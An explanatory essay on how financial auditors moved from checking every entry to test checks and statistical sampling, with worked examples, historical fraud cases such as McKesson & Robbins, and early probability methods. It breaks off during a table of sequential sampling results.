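# How financial auditors moved from checking every entry to statistical sampling and data analytics

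## What a financial audit does and why it cannot read everything

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. Once a year the company's managers prepare financial statements, which report what the company owns, what it owes and what it earned. An outside accountant, the auditor, then gathers evidence about those statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* defines auditing as the "independent verification of the fairness of these financial statements".

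The numbers in a company's financial statements are based on individual records of sales, purchases, wages and payments, and a sizable company has more of these than its auditor can read. Since the nineteenth century, auditors have checked every entry, checked a part chosen by judgment, drawn statistical samples and, most recently, run computer tests over entire ledgers. Anyone who wants to vouch for a deployed AI system from its logs faces a similar problem, which auditors have worked on for well over a century.

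### One sale, from invoice to financial statement

Suppose a wholesaler of garden tools sells a shop ten hedge trimmers for $1,200 on 28 December, payable in thirty days. The sale produces an order from the shop, a shipping document from the warehouse, and an invoice. An auditor can compare the invoice with the other two documents to check whether the shop ordered the goods, whether they left the warehouse before the year ended, and whether the price is the one agreed.

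A bookkeeper or, more often, software turns the invoice into a journal entry. Under double-entry bookkeeping, each entry has two equal sides. Here the wholesaler adds $1,200 to accounts receivable (the money that customers owe it) and $1,200 to sales. A second entry takes the cost of the trimmers out of inventory. Entries also include details such as when they were made and by whom. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial ledger for a garden-tools trader in which each line has three dates (of the document, of the posting and of its entry into the system), an account, an amount, a debit or credit flag, a tax rate and the name of the user. Auditors can use these details to choose entries to check, such as one typed in on a Sunday or weeks after the date on the document, though such an entry may be perfectly proper.

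Journal entries flow into the general ledger, the company's full set of accounts, which links daily transactions to the published statements. At this step the auditor can add up the entries again and check that none was lost or duplicated on the way from the sales system.

At the close of 31 December, the balance of the receivables account is the total that all customers owe, including the shop's $1,200. The auditor can write to the shop to confirm the debt, or wait to see whether the payment arrives in January. The debt's value also matters, since a debt from a shop about to go bankrupt is worth less than $1,200. Finally, the balance becomes one line in the financial statements, and the sale is included in another line, revenue. The auditor still has to check that both lines agree with the ledger and are correctly described.

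The direction of a check determines which errors an auditor can find. An auditor who starts from the ledger and works back to the shipping documents can catch a recorded sale that never took place, but not a real sale that nobody recorded, because there is no entry to start from. *AS 2315*, the US sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, uses this example. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can sample the shipping documents and look for each one in the ledger. In statistics, the population is the complete set of records about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion, and the sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The ledger is a bad sampling frame for finding unrecorded sales because it leaves out part of the population.

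### Who hires the auditor and who relies on the opinion

The existence of audits is usually explained by the separation of owners and managers. Shareholders own a company but don't run it, so they depend on the managers to tell them how it is doing. *Auditing*, Maltby and Chandler's survey of the subject's history, credits the best-known version of this argument to Watts and Zimmerman, who argued in 1983 that both sides want the audit, owners to confirm what the managers tell them and managers to show that they are honest.

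The weak point in this account is the auditor's incentives. Maltby and Chandler cite Armstrong's 1991 objection that managers, not shareholders, normally engage the auditor. The profession gains from a reputation for independence, but an individual auditor may gain more from keeping a client happy. Lawmakers have tried to make auditors less dependent on managers. In US listed companies, for instance, a committee of independent directors now has to appoint the auditor and set the fee, although the company being audited still pays it.

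Who may rely on an audit depends on the country. The auditor's report on TCE Group (2026), a British company, is addressed "solely to the Company's members, as a body", meaning the shareholders collectively. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general responsibilities, starts from a duty to protect investors. Its list of people who use financial statements includes existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. It also makes managers responsible for the statements and the auditor responsible only for the opinion on them.

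### Reasonable assurance and materiality

To give that opinion, the auditor has to obtain reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement. The opinion is not a guarantee, because the assurance is reasonable rather than absolute and covers only material misstatements.

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts say and what they should say. The PCAOB describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance", without attaching a percentage to "high". It says that auditors reach this level by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level". Standard-setters later split this risk into components that are multiplied together.

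Materiality is about size and consequence. Misstatements are material, in the wording of the TCE Group report, if one could reasonably expect them, singly or together, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors turn this into a sum of money before they start work. For the 2025 accounts of Zotefoams, a British maker of foam materials, the auditor set overall materiality at £1,023,000, which was 5% of profit before tax. Two smaller figures follow from it:

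| Threshold | Amount | Share of overall materiality | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall materiality | £1,023,000 | 100% | Judging the statements as a whole |
| Performance materiality | £716,000 | 70% | Planning the detailed testing |
| Triviality | £51,000 | 5% | Setting aside differences too small to matter |

The middle figure is a safety margin. Several misstatements that are each below £1,023,000 can exceed it together, and the auditor will miss some, so the auditor has to test to a lower threshold than the final one. This lower threshold also directly affects how much the auditor reads. At NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, the auditor used performance materiality of £2,250,000, or 75% of the overall figure, to determine sample sizes, among other things. The auditor chose 75% based on its judgment of the company's history of misstatements, the strength of its controls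 and the risk that small differences would add up.

Zotefoams's accounts would have to include 853 invented sales of $1,200 each (treating the dollars as pounds) before the total exceeded overall materiality. A single invented sale matters to the auditor mainly as a sign that there may be others.

These thresholds are less exact than they look. Zotefoams's overall materiality for 2024 was £700,000, so a misstatement of £800,000 would have been above the threshold that year and below it the next. In the Federal Register (1999), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not object to using a rule of thumb such as 5% as a first step, but said it could not replace a full analysis, because a matter is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. A small misstatement that turns a loss into a profit could meet that test.

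### Controls and amounts, errors and frauds

A company has its own procedures, called internal controls, for preventing or catching errors and fraud. The wholesaler might require a manager to approve every credit sale above $1,000 and bar the person who records sales from handling incoming payments.

This gives the auditor two different things to test. A test of controls (a "compliance test" in older texts) asks whether people followed the procedure: did a manager approve the hedge-trimmer sale? Its result is a rate, such as three missing approvals in a hundred sales. A substantive test asks whether the amount is right, and its result is a sum of money. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* has a simple notation for it. If Yᵢ is the recorded amount of item i, and Xᵢ is the correct amount as the auditor establishes it, the misstatement in that item is

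Dᵢ = Yᵢ − Xᵢ

A positive Dᵢ is an overstatement and a negative one an understatement. The auditor wants to know D, the sum of the Dᵢ over all items, which is the misstatement in the balance. The ledger lists every Yᵢ, but finding each Xᵢ takes work, and the auditor learns it only for the items he or she examines.

The two tests can give different results. The PCAOB points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still be properly authorised and for the right amount, so misstatements are ordinarily less frequent than breaches of the controls. Conversely, a manager can sign off on a sale that never happened. Auditors still use tests of controls to decide how much substantive testing they need, and a smaller substantive sample will do if the controls seem to work. Some controls, such as keeping two jobs in separate hands, can hardly be sampled because they often leave no document behind.

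Misstatements can also be either errors or fraud. A bookkeeper who types $12,000 instead of $1,200 has made an error, while a sales manager who invents the shop's order because he is short of a target has committed fraud. Both make receivables too high, and the auditor's duty to obtain reasonable assurance covers both. Most recording mistakes seem to be unintentional. Hylas and Ashton surveyed the audits of one large accounting firm in 1982 and found that unintentional human error was the most likely cause.

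Fraud can be harder to find than error. An error usually leaves a contradiction in the files, since the shop's order still shows $1,200, but somebody committing fraud has a reason to forge the order as well. A senior manager may also be able to tell staff to skip the controls. Fraud casts doubt on the people who supply the rest of the evidence, which is presumably why the PCAOB expects auditors to reconsider more of their work after finding a fraud than after finding an error, whatever the amount.

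### Too many entries to read

A large company with many small transactions can record an enormous number of entries. In *Ensuring Precision and Integrity*, published in April 2024, engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber wrote that its accounting platform handles approximately 1.5 billion journal entries a day. A person who spent one minute on each entry and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 12,500 years to read one day's entries.

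Uber is an extreme case, but checking every entry is also impractical at more ordinary companies. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) worked with the real ledgers of four audit clients, which held between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. At a minute per posting, one auditor working full-time would need about a week and a half for the smallest ledger and well over two years for the largest. A minute is hardly enough to fetch an invoice, let alone write to a customer and wait for a reply.

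The PCAOB considers sampling justified when the cost and time of examining all the data outweigh the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. Otherwise, the auditor has to examine everything, which is seldom necessary for a whole set of records, according to its standard. Auditors do often examine part of a set in full. They check every item that could by itself hold a misstatement too large to accept, then sample from the rest.

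### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk

*AS 2315* divides the uncertainty in an audit into two parts. Sampling risk is the possibility that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than applying the same test to every item would. Nonsampling risk is everything else that can lead the auditor to a wrong conclusion.

When an auditor tests amounts, sampling risk can lead to two wrong conclusions. Incorrect acceptance means concluding that a balance is free of material misstatement when it is not. Incorrect rejection means concluding that a balance is materially misstated when it is not.

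Two examples in the standard together show how both arise. In one, the auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and divides by the fraction examined to project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population ($3,000 ÷ (50/1,000) = $60,000). In the other, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, which is the most the auditor can accept in that account.

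Suppose the $1 million account consists of 1,000 invoices, 20 of which are fictitious, at $3,000 each. The true overstatement is $60,000, which is too much. A random sample of 50 invoices has about a 35% chance of including none of the 20. If that happens, the auditor projects a misstatement of zero and accepts the overstated balance. With a sample of 100, the chance falls to about 12%.

Suppose instead that only one invoice is fictitious. The true overstatement is $3,000, well within the limit. But a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including that invoice. If it does, the projected overstatement is $60,000, and the auditor has grounds to reject an acceptable balance.

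Wrongly suspecting a correct balance does less harm than accepting a misstated one. The auditor will normally do more work, which will normally clear the balance, so the loss is in time and fees. When an auditor accepts a misstated balance, nobody has a reason to look again. Tests of controls carry the same two risks, since the auditor can trust a control that does not work or distrust one that does.

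Examining all 1,000 invoices eliminates sampling risk but leaves nonsampling risk unchanged. Suppose the auditor matches each invoice with a shipping document, and whoever invented the 20 sales also forged 20 convincing shipping documents. The auditor will find nothing wrong whether they check 50 invoices, 100 or all 1,000. The PCAOB notes that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction "and still fail to detect a material misstatement". The auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document, it says, or may choose an unsuitable procedure. For instance, writing to every customer in the ledger will not reliably reveal debts that the ledger leaves out.

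The two risks also call for different remedies. An auditor can calculate the sampling risk of a random sample in advance and reduce it by taking a larger sample. There is no such calculation for the chance that a forgery will fool the auditor. The PCAOB says that adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of a firm's practice can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level", which seems optimistic when somebody inside the company is working to deceive the auditor.

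## From checking every entry to checking a part, 1840s to 1940s

In 1849, after a boom in railway shares had ended in crisis, a committee of the House of Lords said that an auditor of railway accounts should compare the entries in the books with the vouchers (the receipts and other papers behind them) and look into the authority for each kind of payment. Maltby and Chandler find it unclear whether the committee was describing what auditors already did or what it wanted them to start doing. The same doubt affects much of the early history of auditing, because accounting firms seldom kept old working papers and historians depend on textbooks, law reports and the memories of retired accountants.

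Matthews (2006) added interviews and a postal questionnaire to these sources. He calls the traditional British method the bookkeeping audit. The auditor vouched the entries, checked that the bookkeeper had copied them correctly from book to book, and added up the columns again. Accountants called this checking "ticking and bashing". The auditor often did a fair share of the client's accounting as well.

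### Vouching, calling over and adding up

Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing*, an English textbook of 1892, gives detailed instructions for this work. The New York accountant Robert Montgomery last revised it for American readers in 1909.

To vouch an entry is to obtain evidence, usually a document, that the transaction took place. For a payment, the auditor wanted a receipt, preferably on the payee's own printed form, since a form supplied by the payer proved less. He then defaced the receipt so that nobody could use it to support a second entry. He might tick, initial or rubber-stamp it, and some auditors cut out their initial with a conductor's punch.

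Audit clerks next checked the postings, which were the amounts a bookkeeper had copied from a daybook or cash book to accounts in the ledger. They worked in pairs, by a method known as "calling over". For the wholesaler's hedge trimmers, one clerk would read $1,200 aloud from the shop's account in the ledger, and the other would find the same sum in the sales book and tick it. Dicksee generally preferred to call from the ledger back to the earlier books because this more quickly exposed any customer's account that the bookkeeper had credited with cash that never arrived. Clerks had to say "cents", or $200.25 might be heard as $225.00. Dicksee conceded that the work was mechanical and apt to send people to sleep. It still demanded care, because any entry left without a tick had to be investigated, and a clerk who merely assumed he had ticked an item could let a fraud through.

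The clerks also added up the columns again, including the totals carried forward from one page to the next, where errors were frequent. In some extensive frauds, the auditor checked the balances in a ledger one day and their addition the next, and somebody altered the balances overnight. One precaution was to use a slightly different tick for any figure that already showed a correction, without telling the bookkeeper what the difference meant. A correction made after the audit clerk's visit would then stand out.

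This work took the auditor as far as the trial balance, the list of every ledger account with its balance. He still had to consider whether customers would pay their debts and whether the company had written enough off the value of its machinery. But the three routines took up much of the clerks' time, and in Matthews's account they characterised the British audit for about a century.

### Why auditors stopped short

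British law left open how much an auditor had to check. Parliament made audits compulsory for joint-stock companies in 1844, voluntary in 1856 and compulsory again in 1900. Some accountants thought it enough to compare the balance sheet with the books, and others wanted to trace every transaction to its source. Dicksee thought that the first approach was worthless, and that the second was seldom necessary and "quite impossible" except in very small businesses.

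He printed a set of instructions modelled on those an English accounting office had used for many years. They required the clerk to check all the postings in the general ledger but only a portion of the bank deposits. For the individual ledgers, which might hold thousands of customers' accounts, the clerk had to ask his superior how much to check.

The most obvious obstacle to checking every entry was company size. In 1896 the accountant Frederick Whinney gave evidence to another Lords committee, on a bill that would have made auditors check the debts owed to a company. He said this was impossible for large companies with, say, 1,000 debtors, and mentioned one case with 750,000. At a minute per debtor, that is more than six years' work for one clerk. Whinney suggested instead that auditors take the total owed by all debtors, obtain schedules of the individual balances and test those if necessary.

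Low fees also limited how much auditors checked. Dicksee and Montgomery complained of auditors who took on large companies for a very small fee, often fixed in advance, that covered only "a mere skimming" of the company's affairs. An auditor might therefore check only some entries because he had judged where errors were likely, or because the fee was too low for more work.

Companies' own procedures also made some of the checking redundant. One was keeping a control account, which holds the total owed by all customers in the general ledger. If the individual customer balances add up to the same total, the auditor has tested the arithmetic of thousands of postings at once. This check does not reveal a sale posted to the wrong customer, since the total is still right, or an invented sale that the bookkeeper has entered in both the control account and a customer's account.

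Another was the division of work, which accountants then called internal check. Fraud was common in wages, and workers' signatures proved little, because some workers could only make a mark and others might split the excess with the paying clerk. Dicksee therefore recommended that foremen certify the hours, one office clerk calculate the pay, a second check it, and the cashier hand out the money in front of a factory manager, so that a thief would need several accomplices. The auditor was to check whether people followed this system, perhaps by turning up unannounced on payday, and to compare "a week or two's wages taken at random" with the original time records. Auditors today would call this a test of controls followed by a small substantive test.

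*Some Historical Auditing Milestones* (Brown and Salquist, 1972) traces both internal controls and partial checking to the growth of companies. Once a business was too big for one manager to supervise, it needed internal controls, and it was also too big for an auditor to check in detail.

### Test checks

When auditors began examining only a selection of entries instead of all of them, they called this a test, or test check. They used judgment to choose what to examine, commonly in one of two ways.

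In a block test, the auditor examined everything in chosen stretches of the records, such as all the entries for March and October, or all the customers whose names began with A, B or C. This was convenient because bookkeepers filed papers by date or name, and it let the auditor follow an unbroken run of transactions and notice gaps. However, it gave no direct evidence about the records outside those stretches. If the auditor always chose the same months, a bookkeeper could learn which ones and steal in the others.

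An auditor using a threshold examined every item above a set amount. Suppose the garden-tools wholesaler issues 10,000 invoices a year, worth $6 million in total, and the 300 invoices above $10,000 add up to $4 million. By checking those 300, the auditor covers two thirds of the value with 3% of the invoices. But the auditor will never check the $1,200 invoice for hedge trimmers, or any fraudulent invoice that somebody deliberately keeps below the threshold.

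Some tests were designed around a particular fraud. *Auditing* reprints an article by D. J. Tompkins, an officer of a company that insured employers against dishonest staff. He reckoned that three quarters of the thefts by treasurers and cashiers involved "lapping". The cashier pockets a payment from customer A. When a cheque arrives from B, he banks it but records it as A's payment. He then needs C's cheque to cover B, and has to go on like this until he repays the money or somebody catches him. The daily totals always agree, but the individual items do not, as in Tompkins's example for one 5 September:

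| Receipts in the cash book | Amount | Items on the bank deposit slip | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown | $149.70 | Cheque | $300.00 |
| Smith | $205.00 | Cheque | $275.00 |
| Jones | $310.00 | Cheque | $160.00 |
| Roberts | $180.00 | Cheque | $121.70 |
| Moore | $45.00 | Cheque | $45.00 |
| Thomas | $22.50 | Currency | $10.50 |
| Total | $912.20 | Total | $912.20 |

Tompkins advised auditors to compare the items for three or four days in each month. They could also write to customers to ask what they owed, and he thought ten or fifteen representative accounts would be enough for a ledger of a hundred. He reasoned that a cashier who hides a sizable theft by lapping must tamper with many accounts, so even a small test should include one of them. That seems right for lapping, but the reasoning does not apply to a fraud in a single large entry. Tompkins also reported that typical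 losses at large railway freight stations had fallen from $10,000 or more to $2,000 or $3,000 after auditors began testing customers' balances there. He was an insurer urging more such tests, and he did not say what else had changed at the stations.

Nobody calculated how often a test check would miss the errors it was meant to find, and critics began to attack this omission in the 1930s. The courts did not ask for a calculation either. In the London and General Bank case of 1895, Lord Justice Lindley said that where nothing looked suspicious, people in business checked "a few cases at haphazard" and, if these were in order, trusted the rest. He thought an auditor could reasonably do the same.

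### The Kingston Cotton Mill ruling

A year later the Court of Appeal had to decide how far an auditor could rely on a manager's word. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill had overstated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of each year from 1890 to 1893. The company was losing money, but its accounts showed profits and it kept paying dividends until it collapsed.

The Hawke's Bay Herald's *The Duties of Auditors*, a New Zealand editorial of July 1896, reprinted long passages of the judgment. The auditors had taken the value of the stock from a summary signed by the manager. They checked that the summary agreed with the detailed accounts in the stock journal but did not check those accounts any further. The figure appeared in the balance sheet with the words "as per manager's certificate".

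The trial judge ordered the auditors to make good the dividends. He pointed out that the company's other books recorded how much cotton it had bought and how much yarn it had sold. Spinning wasted 20 to 25% of the cotton, so anyone could have estimated how much stock was left. For example, suppose a mill started the year with no stock, bought 1,000,000 pounds of cotton and sold 700,000 pounds of yarn (the figures are invented). The yarn would have used up at least 875,000 pounds of cotton, so a stock journal listing more than 125,000 pounds at the end of the year would be wrong.

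The Court of Appeal accepted that this comparison would have exposed the fraud, but unanimously cleared the auditors. It held that an auditor had to use reasonable care, and that what was reasonable depended on whether there was anything to arouse suspicion. In this case there was nothing to arouse it. The manager had a high reputation and everyone trusted him, and nobody thought of making the comparison until suspicion arose. The court also said that "it is no part of an auditor's duty to take stock".

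One London newspaper complained that the ruling reduced auditors to counting machines. The Herald disagreed, arguing that an accountant could not be an expert on every kind of merchandise. This is a fair reason for not valuing yarn, but a weaker one for not subtracting sales from purchases, which required a bookkeeper's skills and three totals already in the books. The subtraction would also have taken much less time than checking a year's postings.

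The ruling lasted. Chandler (1996) writes in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* that the two cases of 1895 and 1896 appeared to have settled what auditors were responsible for, a question on which Dicksee had found the profession divided only a few years before. American courts had decided hardly anything on the subject, and Montgomery told accountants in the United States, in his edition, to treat the English decisions as their guide.

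### McKesson & Robbins

In December 1938 it emerged that a large part of the business of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, did not exist. Two years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that about $19 million of the $87 million of assets in the company's 1937 accounts was fictitious: $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank.

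The president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had a conviction for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked for the company under another name, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping and warehousing. A third brother, outside the company, ran sham firms. On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold the drugs abroad, and a Montreal bank, Manning & Company, collected the money and paid the suppliers. Smith, Manning and the suppliers were all either inventions or fronts.

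In earlier years, McKesson had paid real cash for non-existent drugs, and most of it came back as payment for non-existent sales. About $24.8 million went out this way, and all but $2.9 million returned. Most of the missing $19 million was therefore profit that the brothers had invented and added to the accounts year after year, not money they had stolen.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had not been idle. In a statement of facts for its members, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) put their work on the 1937 audit at 21,000 hours, or more than ten years for one person. The main steps in the crude-drug business, by the auditors' own testimony, were these:

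- They agreed the list of customers' balances with the ledgers, and the total with the control account.
- They made test checks of charges to the customers' accounts, of which the crude-drug business had more than 700, against copies of invoices and shipping advices.
- They looked at payments after the end of the year and saw that customers were apparently settling their debts.
- They compared the prices of the drugs with purchase invoices and with quotations in trade journals.
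- They received letters from the five suppliers, by post at their own offices, confirming how much stock each one held.

The invoices, shipping advices, bank statements and suppliers' letters all appear to have been forged. A clerk who vouched every entry would have found a matching paper each time, so more checking of the same kind would have achieved little. This was a failure of nonsampling risk rather than of sampling. The forged records were better than many real ones. When the news broke, according to TIME's *ACCOUNTING*, a Price, Waterhouse man exclaimed that the crude-drug department was "the best-run department in the business".

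The auditors had not gone to look at the drugs or written to the customers, in this department or any other. When they suggested writing to the customers, Coster asked them not to. They agreed that it was unnecessary because the accounts showed prompt payments and no bad debts, and because Smith guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000.

Letters to customers would probably have exposed the fraud. The SEC found that the foreign firms named in the ledger were real but had done no business of this kind with McKesson, so most would presumably have replied that they owed nothing. The auditors did have letters from suppliers, but the Musicas controlled their contents, and outside evidence was useful only if it came from somebody the fraudsters did not control.

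Thirty years earlier, Dicksee and Montgomery had already called direct confirmation the only satisfactory way to verify customers' accounts. But they added that an auditor must have the client's permission to write to customers, and at McKesson, Coster was the one who could give or refuse it.

### Evidence from outside the books

The profession acted quickly. A committee of the American Institute of Accountants reported in May 1939, and in September the Institute's annual meeting approved a modified version of the report, *Extensions of auditing procedure* (1939). The Institute reissued it in October as the first of its Statements on Auditing Procedure. Auditors now had to attend a client's stock count and write directly to its debtors, where practicable and reasonable. The English court of 1896 had let auditors accept the manager's word for the stock figure.

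A year later, American accountants met in Memphis to share their experiences. *Experiences with Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1940), the record of the meeting, shows that some outside evidence was hard to get. Edward Wilcox of Chicago asked what to do when a client's big customers, such as Sears, Roebuck, replied that they could not tell from their records what they owed. John Lindquist, who had just given the talk on receivables, admitted that he had no answer. Others relied on shipping records, which again came from inside the client. A St. Louis accountant thought it unreasonable to send letters to the customers of large department stores and feared that doing so would harm business.

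Partial checks had successes too. New Jersey required auditors of its municipalities to confirm 10% of unpaid taxes with the taxpayers, and William Welcker of Philadelphia said he and his colleagues had uncovered several shortages this way.

Stock counts were less work than many had feared, because auditors mostly watched how the client's staff counted and did only a little counting themselves. Prior Sinclair described a manufacturer where two men could count 67% of the value of the manufactured stock in a day, since it consisted of fully assembled units with serial numbers. Auditors would not count small items such as screws and washers. The new rules extended test checks to the warehouse and the post room. They changed the kind of evidence auditors collected but left auditors to judge how much to collect.

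Guidance from 1936 had called for auditors to consider whether a client's system of internal controls was adequate. Samuel Broad, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the new rules required them to judge whether it was effective, meaning whether it worked in practice. McKesson had shown the limit of even this test, because the people meant to check one another there were brothers. To put more distance between auditors and management, the SEC also recommended that directors who were not company officers nominate the auditors and that shareholders elect them.

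### Who ever had every entry checked

Around the start of the twentieth century, accountants in the United States described a change from detailed audits to test audits, which fits the common story that auditors once checked everything and later learned to sample. By 1917, the articles that became the American Institute of Accountants' *Duties of the Junior Accountant* treated "checking and testing postings" as a single topic. In 1929, official audit guidelines made evaluating internal control a regular part of the work. Myers (1985) compared successive editions of the textbook that Montgomery later wrote himself, and found that the emphasis moved from "chasing entries through the books" to whether the values in the accounts were fair. It later moved partly back to entries, when auditors began tracing them to test internal controls.

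Britain changed much later. Matthews concludes that the bookkeeping audit was typical there until the 1960s and gave way as clients grew and employed better-trained accounting staff. The type of client helps explain the contrast with Whinney's evidence of 1896. The typical client was a small business whose auditor also wrote up part of its books. An accountant who has prepared the accounts has already handled most of the entries, so checking everything was feasible and took little extra work.

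In *A History of Auditing*, Matthews attributes the diversity of British practice largely to the different types of client, and says that auditors of large companies tested only part of the records from the very beginning. Whinney's 750,000 debtors and Lindley's remark about haphazard selection support this. The claim that auditors once checked every entry is therefore roughly true of small British firms until the middle of the twentieth century, but false of railways, banks and large manufacturers at any date. The evidence for small firms is better for the later decades, which Matthews's interviewees could remember, than for the nineteenth century, where it comes mostly from books of advice.

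The historian Michael Power, whose work Maltby and Chandler review, goes further and argues that auditors tested selectively for about thirty years before their textbooks discussed it. In his view, the talk of scientific sampling that began in the 1930s served to justify a habit auditors had adopted because it saved money. The dates need some adjustment, since Montgomery already openly recommended test checks in his 1909 edition, though he gave no rule for how many items to examine. Dicksee left that to each auditor's intelligence and experience, and warned that an auditor who misjudged it would probably have to bear the consequences.

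## The first probability calculations and their acceptance, 1933 to 1966

In December 1933, Lewis Carman's article "The Efficacy of Tests" applied probability to a question that Dicksee had left to each auditor's experience: if somebody has hidden a certain number of false entries in the books, how likely is a test check to catch at least one of them? The National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists it as the first publication in accounting to calculate the risk of relying on a sample. Carman needed the check to catch only one false entry, because finding it would give the auditor reason to stop and reconsider how much to examine.

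Suppose that k entries are false and the auditor examines a fraction f of all entries, drawn at random. Each false entry escapes with probability 1 − f. All k of them escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^k, so

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

The chance that a 15% sample includes at least one of 20 false entries is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Carman's table gives it as 19 times in 20. The other figures below come from the same formula.

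| False entries | Chance that a 15% sample catches at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 95% |
| 5 | 56% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 26% |
| 20 | 96% | 14% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 6% |

A modest sample is very likely to expose a scheme with many false entries but will usually miss a single false entry. This supports what Tompkins had argued about lapping. If a cashier has tampered with 20 of a hundred customers' accounts, letters to ten customers drawn at random will reach at least one of the 20 about 90% of the time. If he has tampered with only one account, the chance of reaching that customer is 10%.

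The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 96% chance falls to about 79%. At McKesson & Robbins the chance would have been close to zero for a sample of any size, because every forged invoice had matching papers.

### Random samples against whole months

An auditor using Carman's table also had to assume how many entries were false, which an auditor does not know. Prytherch (1942), in *How Much Test Checking Is Enough?*, derived the number from a sum of money instead. James Carter reproduced Prytherch's example in a master's thesis at Michigan State College, *An Investigation of the Applications of Statistical Method to the Auditing of Sales* (1951). In the example, a company has made 400 purchases totaling $80,000, or $200 each on average. Prytherch supposed that up to 5% of the total, or $4,000, might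 be false. At $200 each, that makes 20 false entries, so by Carman's table the auditor should examine 15% of the purchases, or 60.

The weak step in the calculation is the use of an average. Someone who wants to steal $4,000 may prefer two false purchases of $2,000 to 20 of $200, and a 15% sample would include at least one of the two only 28% of the time.

Prytherch also used probability to criticize the block test of one or two chosen months. Suppose a year's records contain 12 errors and the auditor picks two months at random. If the errors are spread over six months, the auditor has a 1 − (6/12 × 5/11), or 77%, chance of picking at least one of those months. If all 12 errors are in one month, the chance is only one in six. A random sample of the same size, one sixth of all the entries, would catch at least one error about 89% of the time, however the errors were spread.

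On average, both methods find two of the 12 errors. But when all the errors are in one month, the block test finds all 12 in one audit out of six and none in the other five.

Even one in six overstated the chance, because auditors didn't pick their months at random. Bowles (1951), in *Minimum Standards for Testing and Sampling Procedures*, pointed out that they almost never tested February, partly because they were still busy with the December balance sheet. Some also left their coloured pencil ticks in the books year after year, so clerks who looked at the ticks could reliably predict what the next audit would cover. Bowles was a partner in the accounting firm that Robert Montgomery had co-founded, so he presumably knew these habits at first hand.

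### Attribute sampling

Carman's question suits a search for fraud. Tests of controls measure a rate, usually by attribute sampling. The auditor decides in advance what counts as a deviation, draws items at random, and records whether each one is a deviation, regardless of its amount. The auditor then uses the number of deviations in the sample to calculate an upper limit for the rate in the whole population.

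Take the garden-tools wholesaler's rule that a manager must approve every credit sale above $1,000. The auditor draws 59 of these sales at random and finds an approval on each. If 5% of all such sales lacked approval, each draw would have a 95% chance of producing an approved sale, and the chance of 59 in a row would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

This probability is just below 5% (with 58 sales it would be 5.1%). At any deviation rate above 5%, a clean sample of 59 would be even less likely, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

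The 95% is a property of the procedure. An auditor who applies it to many populations with deviation rates of 5% or more will wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty of them. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this wholesaler's rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor knew about the wholesaler beforehand.

When the sample contains d deviations among n items, the upper limit is the rate p at which a result that good or better would have a probability of only 5%:

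Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to d

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i items out of n. One missing approval among the 59 sales raises the upper limit from just under 5% to about 7.8%. To keep the limit below 5% with one deviation, the auditor would have had to plan a sample of 93. A tighter limit also requires a larger sample. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 sales with no deviations.

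According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, auditors apparently used statistics only for tests of controls at first. This is understandable because a missing approval is easy to count and the calculation needs no information about amounts.

### Sequential sampling

An auditor who finds a deviation may be tempted to keep drawing items until the results look better. This invalidates the calculation, because each additional look at the results gives a population with too many errors another chance to pass. Sequential sampling avoids the problem by fixing in advance the results at which the auditor will stop. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University developed the method during the Second World War, when it was used to test munitions. Lawrence Vance, an associate professor at Berkeley, applied it to auditing in his 1950 book *Scientific Method for Auditing*.

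The auditor first chooses two error rates and two risks. In one of Vance's tables, an error rate of 0.5% is acceptable and one of 3% is not, with a 5% risk of rejecting acceptable records and a 10% risk of accepting unacceptable ones.

After checking each item, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 3% by their probability if it is 0.5%. An error is six times as likely at 3% as at 0.5%, so each error multiplies this ratio by 6. A correct item is slightly less likely at 3% (0.97 against 0.995), so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.975. The auditor accepts the records once the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and rejects them once it reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18. Between those limits, the auditor draws more items.

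It takes 89 correct items in a row to bring the ratio below 0.105, and two errors among the first 29 items are enough to bring it above 18. In practice nobody had to do this arithmetic during an audit, because Vance had put the stopping points in a table. These are some of them:

| Items examined | Errors that permit acceptance | Errors that require more items | Errors that require rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
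| 29 | None possible yet | 0 or 1 | 2 or more |
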